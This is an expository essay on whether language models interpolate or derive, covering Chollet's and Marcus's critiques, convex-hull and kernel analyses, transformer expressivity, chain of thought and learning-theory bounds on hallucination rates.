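# Do language models interpolate or derive? Stored knowledge, causal reasoning and factual reliability

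## The claim that language models interpolate and do not derive

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They sometimes answer factual questions with plausible false statements presented as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. One long-standing explanation is that a neural network fits a very flexible curve to its training data and reads its answers off the curve. This is interpolation, which means producing an output for a new input by blending what the network learned from nearby examples. Critics who hold this view say that the network never performs causal derivation, which means computing an answer from a model of what brings the fact about, as an astronomer computes an orbit from Newton's laws. Many of them conclude that language models must go on producing falsehoods, and some conclude that the models cannot produce new knowledge at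 all.

### Training and parametric knowledge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a hypothetical model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, so should "Darwin".

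The model computes these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable constants, the weights, typically number in the billions. Developers set the weights in pretraining, the main stage of training, by running the model over an enormous body of text and comparing its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the phrase continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the cycle repeats. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) estimates that the training text for models from early 2024 contained 13 trillion tokens, which would take one person reading day and night more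 than 164,000 years to finish.

Language models store facts in their weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model will be bad at predicting the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf" unless training has linked the book to its author. But the loss measures only agreement with the text, so training adjusts the weights to fit false sentences just as it does true ones.

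Post-training follows, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people mark which of two responses is better, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from these weights alone, without a supplied document or the web searches that many chatbots now run. The weights contain no separate entry for Virginia Woolf, because the same numbers that store a fact about her also store many other facts.

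### Chollet's interpolative database

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, gives the fullest version of the curve picture in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He first points out that a large enough network can fit any training data. It can even fit images whose labels have been shuffled at random, by memorising them. He then asks why a network ever works on inputs it has not seen.

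Chollet argues that networks can generalize by interpolating because of how their data is structured. A handwritten digit scanned at 28 × 28 pixels is one of 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, nearly all of which look like static. The few that look like digits form a thin, connected surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. One digit can gradually change into another without leaving this surface. A network whose curve roughly follows the surface can recognize a new digit because the new digit lies between digits from the training set. Chollet thinks the same is true of faces, voices and natural language.

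A network therefore needs training examples packed densely over the whole surface, and its outputs stop making sense as inputs move away from those examples. Chollet calls this local generalisation. People are also capable of what he calls extreme generalisation, which means using abstraction and reasoning to handle situations unlike anything they have met, with little or no new data. In his example, a deep network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn launch parameters that land a rocket on the moon. Human engineers can use physics to work out a trajectory and land the rocket in one or a few attempts.

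In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a language model as an unusual kind of database. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, stores its contents along a continuous curve, so a user can also retrieve points between the stored ones. Some of these points are sensible generalisations and others are hallucinations. Besides facts, the database holds what he calls vector programs, which are learned transformations such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. A prompt can retrieve one of these and apply it to a fact. Chollet therefore credits language models with more than a lookup table can do, but he still thinks they produce nothing fundamentally new.

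Chollet's evidence consists mostly of revealing mistakes. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which the two weights are equal. Developers patched that prompt, and others like it, one at a time. Chollet argues that making the models larger cannot fix the problem, because it is inherent in curve fitting, and he reports seeing the same problems in models 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than those of 2017. He makes an exception for systems that search or adapt while they work on a problem, which include much of what people use today. Among them are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text before answering. One of these did well on ARC-AGI, his test of unfamiliar puzzles.

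### Marcus and the British actor

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), traces a single error in an AI-written biography sent to its subject, the actor Harry Shearer. Marcus attributes the biography to Google's AI Overviews. It correctly connected Shearer with *The Simpsons* and with the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it gave the bass player a made-up name, credited Shearer with a part in *Jaws*, and called him British, though he is an American from Los Angeles.

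Marcus attributes the error about Shearer's nationality to the way the model completes a biography's stock opening sentence, "X is a [nationality] actor known for Y", with words that tend to occur together. "Shearer" and "Spinal Tap" occur together often enough for the model to get that detail right. But Shearer also belongs to larger groups, such as actors, comedians and musicians, which include many Britons. The model represents his name as a point in a space with many dimensions, and words near that point are often followed by "British actor", so the model produces that phrase for Shearer too. It does not check the sentence against his Wikipedia page, and it has neither a database of people nor what Marcus calls a world model, an internal representation of how things are that the system could consult.

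Marcus's explanation is plausible, but he inferred it from the output and did not examine the model. Shearer's nationality is well documented, so a shortage of examples can hardly be the whole cause. AI Overviews is also a search product, so the mistake could have arisen when it summarised web pages.

The economist Brad DeLong acknowledges the same difficulty in *Please* (2026). He had asked a chatbot for the second volume of Elisabeth Wheatley's Daindreth fantasy series. It returned a list of five books headed by *Rise of the Sparrows*, a real novel by Sarina Langer, and added two titles that do not exist. DeLong pictures a chatbot as repeatedly jumping to the closest conversation in its training data and copying the next word, but he could not find a route from a conversation about Wheatley to Langer. He still concludes that "without a world model, correlation matrices will always hallucinate".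 Interpolation, loosely understood, explains why invented titles sound right, but it did not help him explain why the chatbot listed Langer's novel.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Two claims that imply different predictions often appear together in these writings. The weak claim is that language models answer factual questions mostly from stored patterns and err most where training data are sparse. The strong claim is that, because language models interpolate, they can neither be reliably factual nor derive anything new.

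| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | Mostly on facts that the training text mentions rarely | On well-documented facts too, since true and false answers come out of one process |
| Effect of scale | Larger models and more text shrink the error rate, with a remainder of rare facts | More facts get stored, but the unreliability stays |
| New questions | Hard when they lie far from the training data; a model may still have learned a rule that covers them | Beyond the model, unless a blend of old answers happens to fit |

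Few researchers would dispute the weak claim. The strong claim also requires the premise that fitting a curve to examples can never produce a network that computes the rule behind them.

Marcus mainly defends the part of the claim about reliability. In *Humans versus Machines* he argues that a language model would make some errors even with perfect training data, because the process that lets it generalise also creates hallucinations. Felin and Holweg defend the part about novelty. They describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. They say humans can hold a belief that goes beyond the existing data, reason causally about what would make it true, and then run experiments that produce new data. They think a system trained to predict from past data has no equivalent ability. The charge that language models are "causal parrots" is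 a related but more formal argument that draws on Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

By late 2026 some prominent critics were defending a narrower position. They accepted that a machine can contribute to a new result, but disputed how far the ability extends and how much of the credit belongs to people. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), grants that a computer working in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, can discover things that no human has. He denies that this amounts to science, where people must first agree on what counts as data. His example is BACON, a program that people claimed in the 1980s had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but which had found a pattern in figures that already fitted them. After OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October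 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit a field in which software can check every proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude that November, Marcus called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* and stressed the months of expert human guidance behind it.

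### Arbitrary and derivable facts

Neither claim distinguishes between kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024) describe two kinds in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, can't be predicted from patterns in other facts. What they call systematic facts, which could also be called derivable, follow from rules or other facts; their example is that 572 is smaller than 120,523. They prove a lower bound on how often certain models will hallucinate arbitrary facts, and find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic ones. They also warn against taking the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

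A language model cannot work out a little-known person's birthday by reasoning. A birth has causes, but the information needed to compute the date from them is harder to get than the date itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model that has not stored the date can look it up, guess with about one chance in 365 of being right, or abstain by answering "I don't know".

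The sum 4357 + 8936 can be worked out without a stored answer. Starting from the right, 7 + 6 is 13, which gives a 3 and carries 1; 5 + 3 + 1 is 9; 3 + 9 is 12, which gives a 2 and carries 1; and 4 + 8 + 1 is 13. The answer is 13,293, and it would be the same if nobody had ever written it down. Storing the answers for all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers would be inefficient when a short procedure covers them all. Calling this procedure "causal" is a slight stretch, since nothing physical brings a sum about, but the rules of addition make the answer true and the procedure follows them. Chollet uses this same sum and maintains that a transformer trained on examples of addition guesses by interpolating between them. Testing that claim requires looking inside trained models.

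A planet's next position is derivable in the fully causal sense. Gravity accelerates the planet towards the sun by GM/r², where r is its distance from the sun and GM is a constant. From its position now and its position one short time step Δt earlier, one can compute the next:

next ≈ 2 × now − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where GM is 1, and the time step is 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) contrast this Newtonian method with a Keplerian one, in which a model fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues the curve. Both methods work for a lone planet. If a second heavy body is close by, the old ellipse no longer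 holds, while the Newtonian method needs only one more term for that body's pull.

So a wrong birthday is poor evidence for the strong claim, because the error is expected under both claims. A perfect causal reasoner with the same training data would do no better, except that it might admit ignorance. Much of the critics' evidence is of this type. No world model, however good, would yield the titles of Wheatley's novels or the name of the bass player in *Spinal Tap*. Shearer's nationality is an intermediate case, because "American" is a safe inference from his birthplace, Los Angeles, but even there the remedy Marcus asks for is to check Wikipedia. The two claims differ over sums and orbits, where a model could in principle have learned the rule and the question is whether it did.

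### Four kinds of evidence

Theorists can prove what any model that meets their assumptions must do, but not how often a particular product errs. Experimenters who generate the training data themselves know the true rule, so they can tell whether a model has learned it or only predicts well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), for example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that forecast orbits accurately but showed little sign of having learned Newtonian mechanics. Researchers who study a model's internals can look for the quantities and steps behind an answer, for example with a linear probe, a simple predictor fit to the network's internal activity. Measurements of deployed models show where errors occur. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models had encoded more than 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and that failures to recall them were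 concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse a fact's usual direction.

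## What interpolation means mathematically, and what it rules out

The premise of the strong claim is that interpolation rules out derivation. Whether it does depends on what interpolation means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

### Three senses of interpolation

In the first sense, a model interpolates when it fits every training point exactly. For example, the curve y = x² passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), but so does y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 these curves give 9 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. So an exact fit to the training data doesn't limit what a model does with a new input. The model might have learned to square numbers or it might produce nonsense, and it would count as interpolating either way.

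In the second sense, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolates when it falls outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the triangle with those corners. The point (0.25, 0.25) is inside it, because it is half of the first corner plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (1, 1) is outside, because reaching it would take a weight of 1 on both the second and the third corner, and those add up to 2.

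Chollet uses "interpolation" in a third sense, to mean movement along a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with training points at 0° and 90°, or (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new point at 45°, or about (0.71, 0.71), is halfway between them along the circle. But the convex hull of the two training points is the straight line segment joining them, whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), so the new point lies outside the hull. It is therefore an interpolation in Chollet's sense but an extrapolation in the convex-hull sense.

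### The convex-hull dispute

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue against the common belief that networks succeed because new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data. An input is outside the hull if it lies further out in some direction than every training example, and a space with more dimensions has many more directions in which this can happen. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi (1988) about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball, followed by one more. As d grows, the probability that the last point lies in the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it.

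At d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples, which is close to Felin and Holweg's estimate of 13 trillion training tokens. At d = 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the theorem describes a limit for evenly spread points. Still, large language models typically represent each token with thousands of numbers, and no conceivable body of text would fill a hull in that many dimensions.

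Balestriero and colleagues also tested photographs, because real data are not spread evenly through a ball. A trained image network represented each picture as 512 numbers, and they kept a random selection of these. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of the test photographs from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They conclude that current models extrapolate almost all the time and still do well, so hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will get a new input right.

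This refutes one version of the critics' claim, but not Chollet's. Balestriero and colleagues considered data on a low-dimensional surface and showed that a one-dimensional curve winding through many dimensions is as hard to enclose in a hull as a cloud of points, because the difficulty depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Their result about hulls is correct, but a point can be outside the hull and still lie between its neighbours on the surface, as the circle shows.

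Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure positions on the surface itself. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each network's last layer before the answer into a few numbers and reconstruct the 128 from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the first network's accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In this compressed space, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

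He also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much more reliably than hull membership did. He could compare the two because about half the test images fell inside the hull when he kept 16 numbers. The networks were more likely to misclassify an image inside the hull but far from any training example than one just outside the hull but close to an example. This is what we would expect from Chollet's local generalisation, although the networks were small image classifiers and a language model might behave differently.

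### Can the claim be tested if the surface is learned?

If interpolation can take place on a surface shaped by training, the claim that networks interpolate could end up covering everything they do. Suppose a network trained on whole numbers up to 100 correctly classes 1,000,001 as odd. This input is far from the training data on the number line. But if the network has learned to represent each number by its remainder after division by 2, then 1,000,001 has the same representation as 1, 3 and 5. We could say that the network is interpolating on a learned surface or that it has learned the rule for odd numbers, and both descriptions fit everything it does. If we use the word this loosely, we can still say that networks interpolate, but we can't infer from this that they don't derive.

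The claim can be tested if its defenders first fix the surface and the measure of distance, then predict which new inputs the network will get wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot came close to this by fitting the compressed space to the training images alone. Another approach is to ask questions on which the rule and the nearest familiar example give different answers, such as Chollet's question about steel and feathers. ChatGPT at first followed the familiar example.

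### Domingos's kernel formula

A theorem in Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) seems to support the lookup picture whatever the geometry of the data. Domingos argues that a trained network is roughly equivalent to a kernel machine, an older kind of program that keeps its training examples, compares each new input with all of them using a similarity function called a kernel, and returns a weighted sum of the similarities.

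The idea behind the proof is simple. When a training step shifts the weights to fit one example better, it also changes the output for every other input. How much an example changes the output for a new input depends on whether the two rely on the same weights. To measure this, take each weight in turn, multiply the sensitivity of one output to that weight by the sensitivity of the other, and add up the products. Call the total K. Then, adding over all steps and examples:

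final output ≈ starting output + sum of (step size × error on the example × K)

A model that multiplies its input by a single weight w illustrates this. Suppose w starts at 0 and the only training example is the input 2 with the target 6. The output's sensitivity to w is the input, so K for two inputs is their product. With a step size of 0.25, one step of gradient descent raises w by 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3, so the model now multiplies by 3. For the new input 10, the formula gives 0 + 0.25 × 6 × (10 × 2) = 30. This is a similarity-weighted sum over the training data, here a single example, and it exactly matches the rule "multiply by 3" even though the new input is five times as large as the training input.

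The formula holds for any model trained this way, including one that has learned a rule, so it cannot show that a network has failed to learn one. It describes how each example contributed to the weights during training. When the network answers a question, it runs its layers without looking up any training examples.

Reading the theorem as mere lookup also faces more specific objections. In an ordinary kernel machine, the programmer chooses the similarity function in advance and each example has a fixed weight. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) points out that in Domingos's version the examples' weights depend on the new input, which makes them hard to interpret. The similarity measure also changes as the network trains. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that two inputs may be far apart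 in ordinary distance but close by this measure, or the reverse, and that real networks clearly outperform comparable machines with a fixed kernel. Much of what a network learns must therefore be in the similarity measure. For example, a network that had learned to tell odd numbers from even ones could treat 1,000,001 and 3 as nearly identical.

Guo and colleagues still think the memory picture is useful. Domingos proved the formula for infinitely small training steps, and they extend it to the randomised training methods that developers use, though the extended version describes the average output over many training runs. They also prove that, for smooth networks whose training has settled, the remaining error lies almost entirely in the parts of the target that the final kernel cannot reach. This is a real limit, but its position depends on what the network has learned, so it is not a fixed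 distance from the data.

### What one pass can compute

Another way to test the premise is to ask what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. In every layer, units called attention heads take weighted averages of information from earlier tokens.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study questions that chain two facts together, such as the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. Both facts are arbitrary, but the answer follows from them. In their general setting, a prompt lists the mothers of n people and then the professions of n people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that one attention layer cannot answer all such questions when

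n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head delivers, and p is the number of bits in each.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Xavier has the question, Grace has the list of mothers, and Faye has the list of professions. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message, but they may not talk to each other. Grace can send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which name that is, so she has to send enough to reconstruct her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, so identifying hers takes n log₂ n bits. A single attention layer has the same limitation, because it gathers from both lists at once. Each head delivers d numbers and one scaling term, which gives the right-hand side of the formula. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is 198,144 bits, and the limit takes effect at about 14,350 people. Beyond that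 point some answers must be wrong, and the guaranteed error rate rises towards one third as n grows.

Peng and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their claim that this is a root cause of hallucination. The theorem covers facts listed in the prompt, while many hallucinations concern facts that the model should have stored in its weights. It also covers only one layer, and large models have dozens. With a second layer, the model can first find the name of John's mother and then use it to look up her profession. But *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) treats each layer as one round of messages and proves that for any fixed number of layers, some chain of compositions is too long for the model, unless the model is very large. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar one-layer result for state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

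*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places nearly all known results about a single pass inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Long addition belongs to this class, so even a single pass can do more than look answers up. But it probably cannot solve problems in which each step needs the result of the one before and the number of steps grows with the input.

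### How chain of thought lifts the limit

A model that writes out its intermediate steps avoids this restriction, because it reads its own text on the next pass. Each pass uses the same number of layers, but writing more text adds more passes. Once the model has written that Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, only a one-step question remains.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a transformer that may write a number of intermediate tokens polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They include most of what people regard as practical computation. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard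 mathematical model of a computer. The proofs use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory, and each step of the machine becomes a short stretch of text.

These results undermine the argument that language models cannot derive answers because they only fit curves. A single pass through a model may only read a value off a complicated curve, but repeated passes over a growing text can carry out any algorithm. However, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs far more intermediate tokens when the chain of compositions is long.

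*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines when intermediate steps make a trained model more accurate. In its main example, a model has seen only products of single digits, multiplications by 10, and additions, so it has never seen a product like 7 × 26. It can still calculate the answer through familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182. Every step stays close to the training data, even though the data contained no questions of this kind. A model that could only interpolate within each step would therefore still produce new answers by chaining the steps.

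The cost is that a mistake changes the later questions. If the model answers 15 to 7 × 2, the next step turns an error of 1 into an error of 10, and the result is 192. Zhang and colleagues measure this with two numbers. One bounds how much the model's answer shifts when a question shifts slightly, and the other bounds how much the next question shifts when the earlier text does. In the simplest case the outcome depends on their product, r, and over K steps the errors multiply by up to

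1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−2)

For 20 steps, this factor is about 2 when r is 0.5, 19 when r is 1, and about 4,400 when r is 1.5. If the model or the steps are not stable in this sense, the final error can be arbitrarily large, even when the model is almost right on each question.

The analysis assumes a method for choosing the steps. In the example, someone has already worked out that 26 can be split into 20 and 6. A critic could fairly reply that choosing the steps is the part that deserves to be called derivation, and that the theory does not explain how a model would learn to do it. Experiments are needed to show how well real models carry out such chains on unfamiliar problems.

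### What training finds

A proof that a transformer can carry out a procedure only has to show that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them. Courtois and colleagues demonstrate this with the task of filling in a shape from its outline. An exact method is to go along each row of pixels and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every mark. They reduced this to a single row of 128 cells and designed a small network for which they could write down perfect weights by hand. Then they trained the same network from random weights on 10,000 examples.

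The narrowest versions never learned the solution unless training started very close to it. Somewhat wider versions learned it every time. After training on rows with 10 marks, they made almost no errors on rows with 20, so they had learned the method and not just the examples. But slightly enlarging one of the network's filters made training fail. Adding extra layers instead produced an approximation with an error of about 0.001 on rows with 10 marks and 0.01 on rows with 20. A larger network trained on full two-dimensional shapes reached 99.8% overlap with the correct answer on its test set, but only 51% on one especially convoluted outline.

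Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos, and conclude that a network learns only by similarity and is never guaranteed to extrapolate correctly. The lack of a guarantee is well supported. But the claim that networks learn only by similarity fits poorly with the networks that did learn the exact method, which were trained by the same procedure and on the same kind of data as the ones that did not.

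Some researchers argue that deep learning is, in effect, a search for short programs that explain the data. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it exactly, but they hypothesize that gradient descent finds similar solutions by a different method.

One argument that networks learn program-like functions is based on the number of parameters they need. To approximate an arbitrary function of d variables to within an error ε, a standard method needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With an error of 0.1, 100 variables and r = 2, that is 10⁵⁰ parameters. Networks succeed with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. A natural candidate is that these functions are built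 from simple reusable steps, as programs are. This would also explain why a network that can memorise shuffled labels still generalises from the true ones, because only the true labels can be generated by a short program.

The best-known example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It first memorises the training sums and does no better than chance on the rest. Long after its training error has almost vanished, it fairly suddenly starts getting the unseen sums right too. Researchers who examined the weights found that it had built a working algorithm for modular addition in the meantime.

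The hypothesis has a problem similar to the one with learned surfaces. A lookup table is also a program, so the hypothesis is informative only if training favours short programs over long ones. There is no agreed way to measure the length of a program spread across continuous weights, or to say when one program becomes another as the weights change smoothly. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which uses only the local slope, could find short programs when searching for them directly is impractically slow. Networks whose whole algorithm researchers can read are still rare and mostly small.

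## How many false statements learning theory predicts

A network that had learned the right procedure for calculating every sum and orbit would still have to respond somehow when a user asked for a stranger's birthday. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from a limited sample, estimates how often such answers will be false. The main results concern base models, which have had pretraining but not post-training, and depend on how well calibrated the model is and how much its training data leave out.

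### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage the forecaster uses. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. For example, giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but it doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with roughly a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. Suppose that one in every million statements in real text gives a certain woman's birthday, always correctly. A model whose training data lacks the date could spread this one-in-a-million probability evenly over all 365 dates. It would be perfectly calibrated, although 364 of the 365 statements are false.

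Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. To show this, Kalai and colleagues take all the statements a model rates above some threshold and consider multiplying their probabilities by a common factor. If the model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, some factor would lower the loss, so training could still easily improve the model. Measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

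### Turing's estimate of what is missing

The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn from a source is not already in the sample. Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the size of the sample, a method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It works because if an item picked at random from the sample had been drawn last, it would have been new exactly when it appears only once in the sample.

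For facts, this share is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about birthdays. Forty celebrities appear 20 times each, and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though 200 of the 240 people are singletons. About one in five further statements should therefore be about someone who isn't in the training set.

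Even a training set that covers much of the web may contain many facts that appear only once. Developers remove duplicates, and Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections a constant share of the items appears once, however large the collection grows. More text would then add new rare facts as fast as it repeated old ones.

Kalai and Vempala's bound combines the two ideas. If 20% of real statements concern facts outside the training data, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. If nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability will go to false statements. The hallucination rate is therefore at least the singleton rate minus the miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

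### From generating statements to judging them

In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result by comparing generation with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

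err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's statements pass the threshold and how often real ones do.

The proof covers both ways of sorting an item wrongly. Suppose the model accepts 10% of all the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model generates. Now suppose the model rejects 30% of the valid items. Then 30% of real text falls below the threshold, and so does 30% of what the model generates, give or take δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false. The 10% and 30% add up to 40%, before subtracting δ and |V|/|E|. This is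 twice the sorting error, which is 20% because each kind of item makes up half the test.

The bound can be very tight. A model that has seen no birthdays and spreads its guesses evenly gives every statement a probability just under the threshold, so it rejects them all. That makes err_iiv ½ and δ 0. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

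### The floor under birthdays

Kalai and colleagues then add questions to the analysis and allow "I don't know" as a valid reply. They assume arbitrary facts, so that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others. For any algorithm that learns from N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. They also prove that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the formulas give:

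| Training examples N | Allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate | Achievable error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The lower bound rises with N because chance has less effect in a larger sample. This doesn't mean that more data makes a model worse. With 100 million examples, the two bounds are close together, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate.

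A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, but it is then no longer calibrated. A model that gives the right date for everyone in its data and says "I don't know" for everyone else never errs. But in the wider body of text that its data was sampled from, about 20% of statements give dates for those other people, so the model abstains far more often than the text does. This makes δ about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. Post-training could move models toward abstaining, although most benchmarks give no credit for it and so reward guessing.

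### What the bound implies about interpolation

The theorem covers any algorithm that turns examples into calibrated probabilities, and its proof doesn't rely on any property of transformers or next-word prediction. The lower bound on errors is therefore the same whether a learner interpolates or reasons causally, so it doesn't support the strong claim. The result supports the weak claim, because the unavoidable errors are on facts that appear in the data once or not at all.

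Derivable facts have no such minimum error rate. The inequality for Is-It-Valid still holds, but the sorting error in it can be zero, since a model that had learned to add could sort every true sum from every false one. The bound also does not apply to arbitrary facts that are repeated in the training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of research articles. Authors and indexes list each title in several places, so few titles are singletons, and there is no statistical reason that a model must invent references. The same reasoning should apply to published novels, such as the fantasy series that DeLong asked about, so his chatbot's invented titles need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store everything in its training data.

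### Letter counting and poor models

Kalai and colleagues look to the model itself to explain errors about derivable facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought, checked each letter, and correctly answered 1. The task is hard partly because these models receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data. If so, V3 failed because it was poorly suited to the task, not because it was missing a fact.

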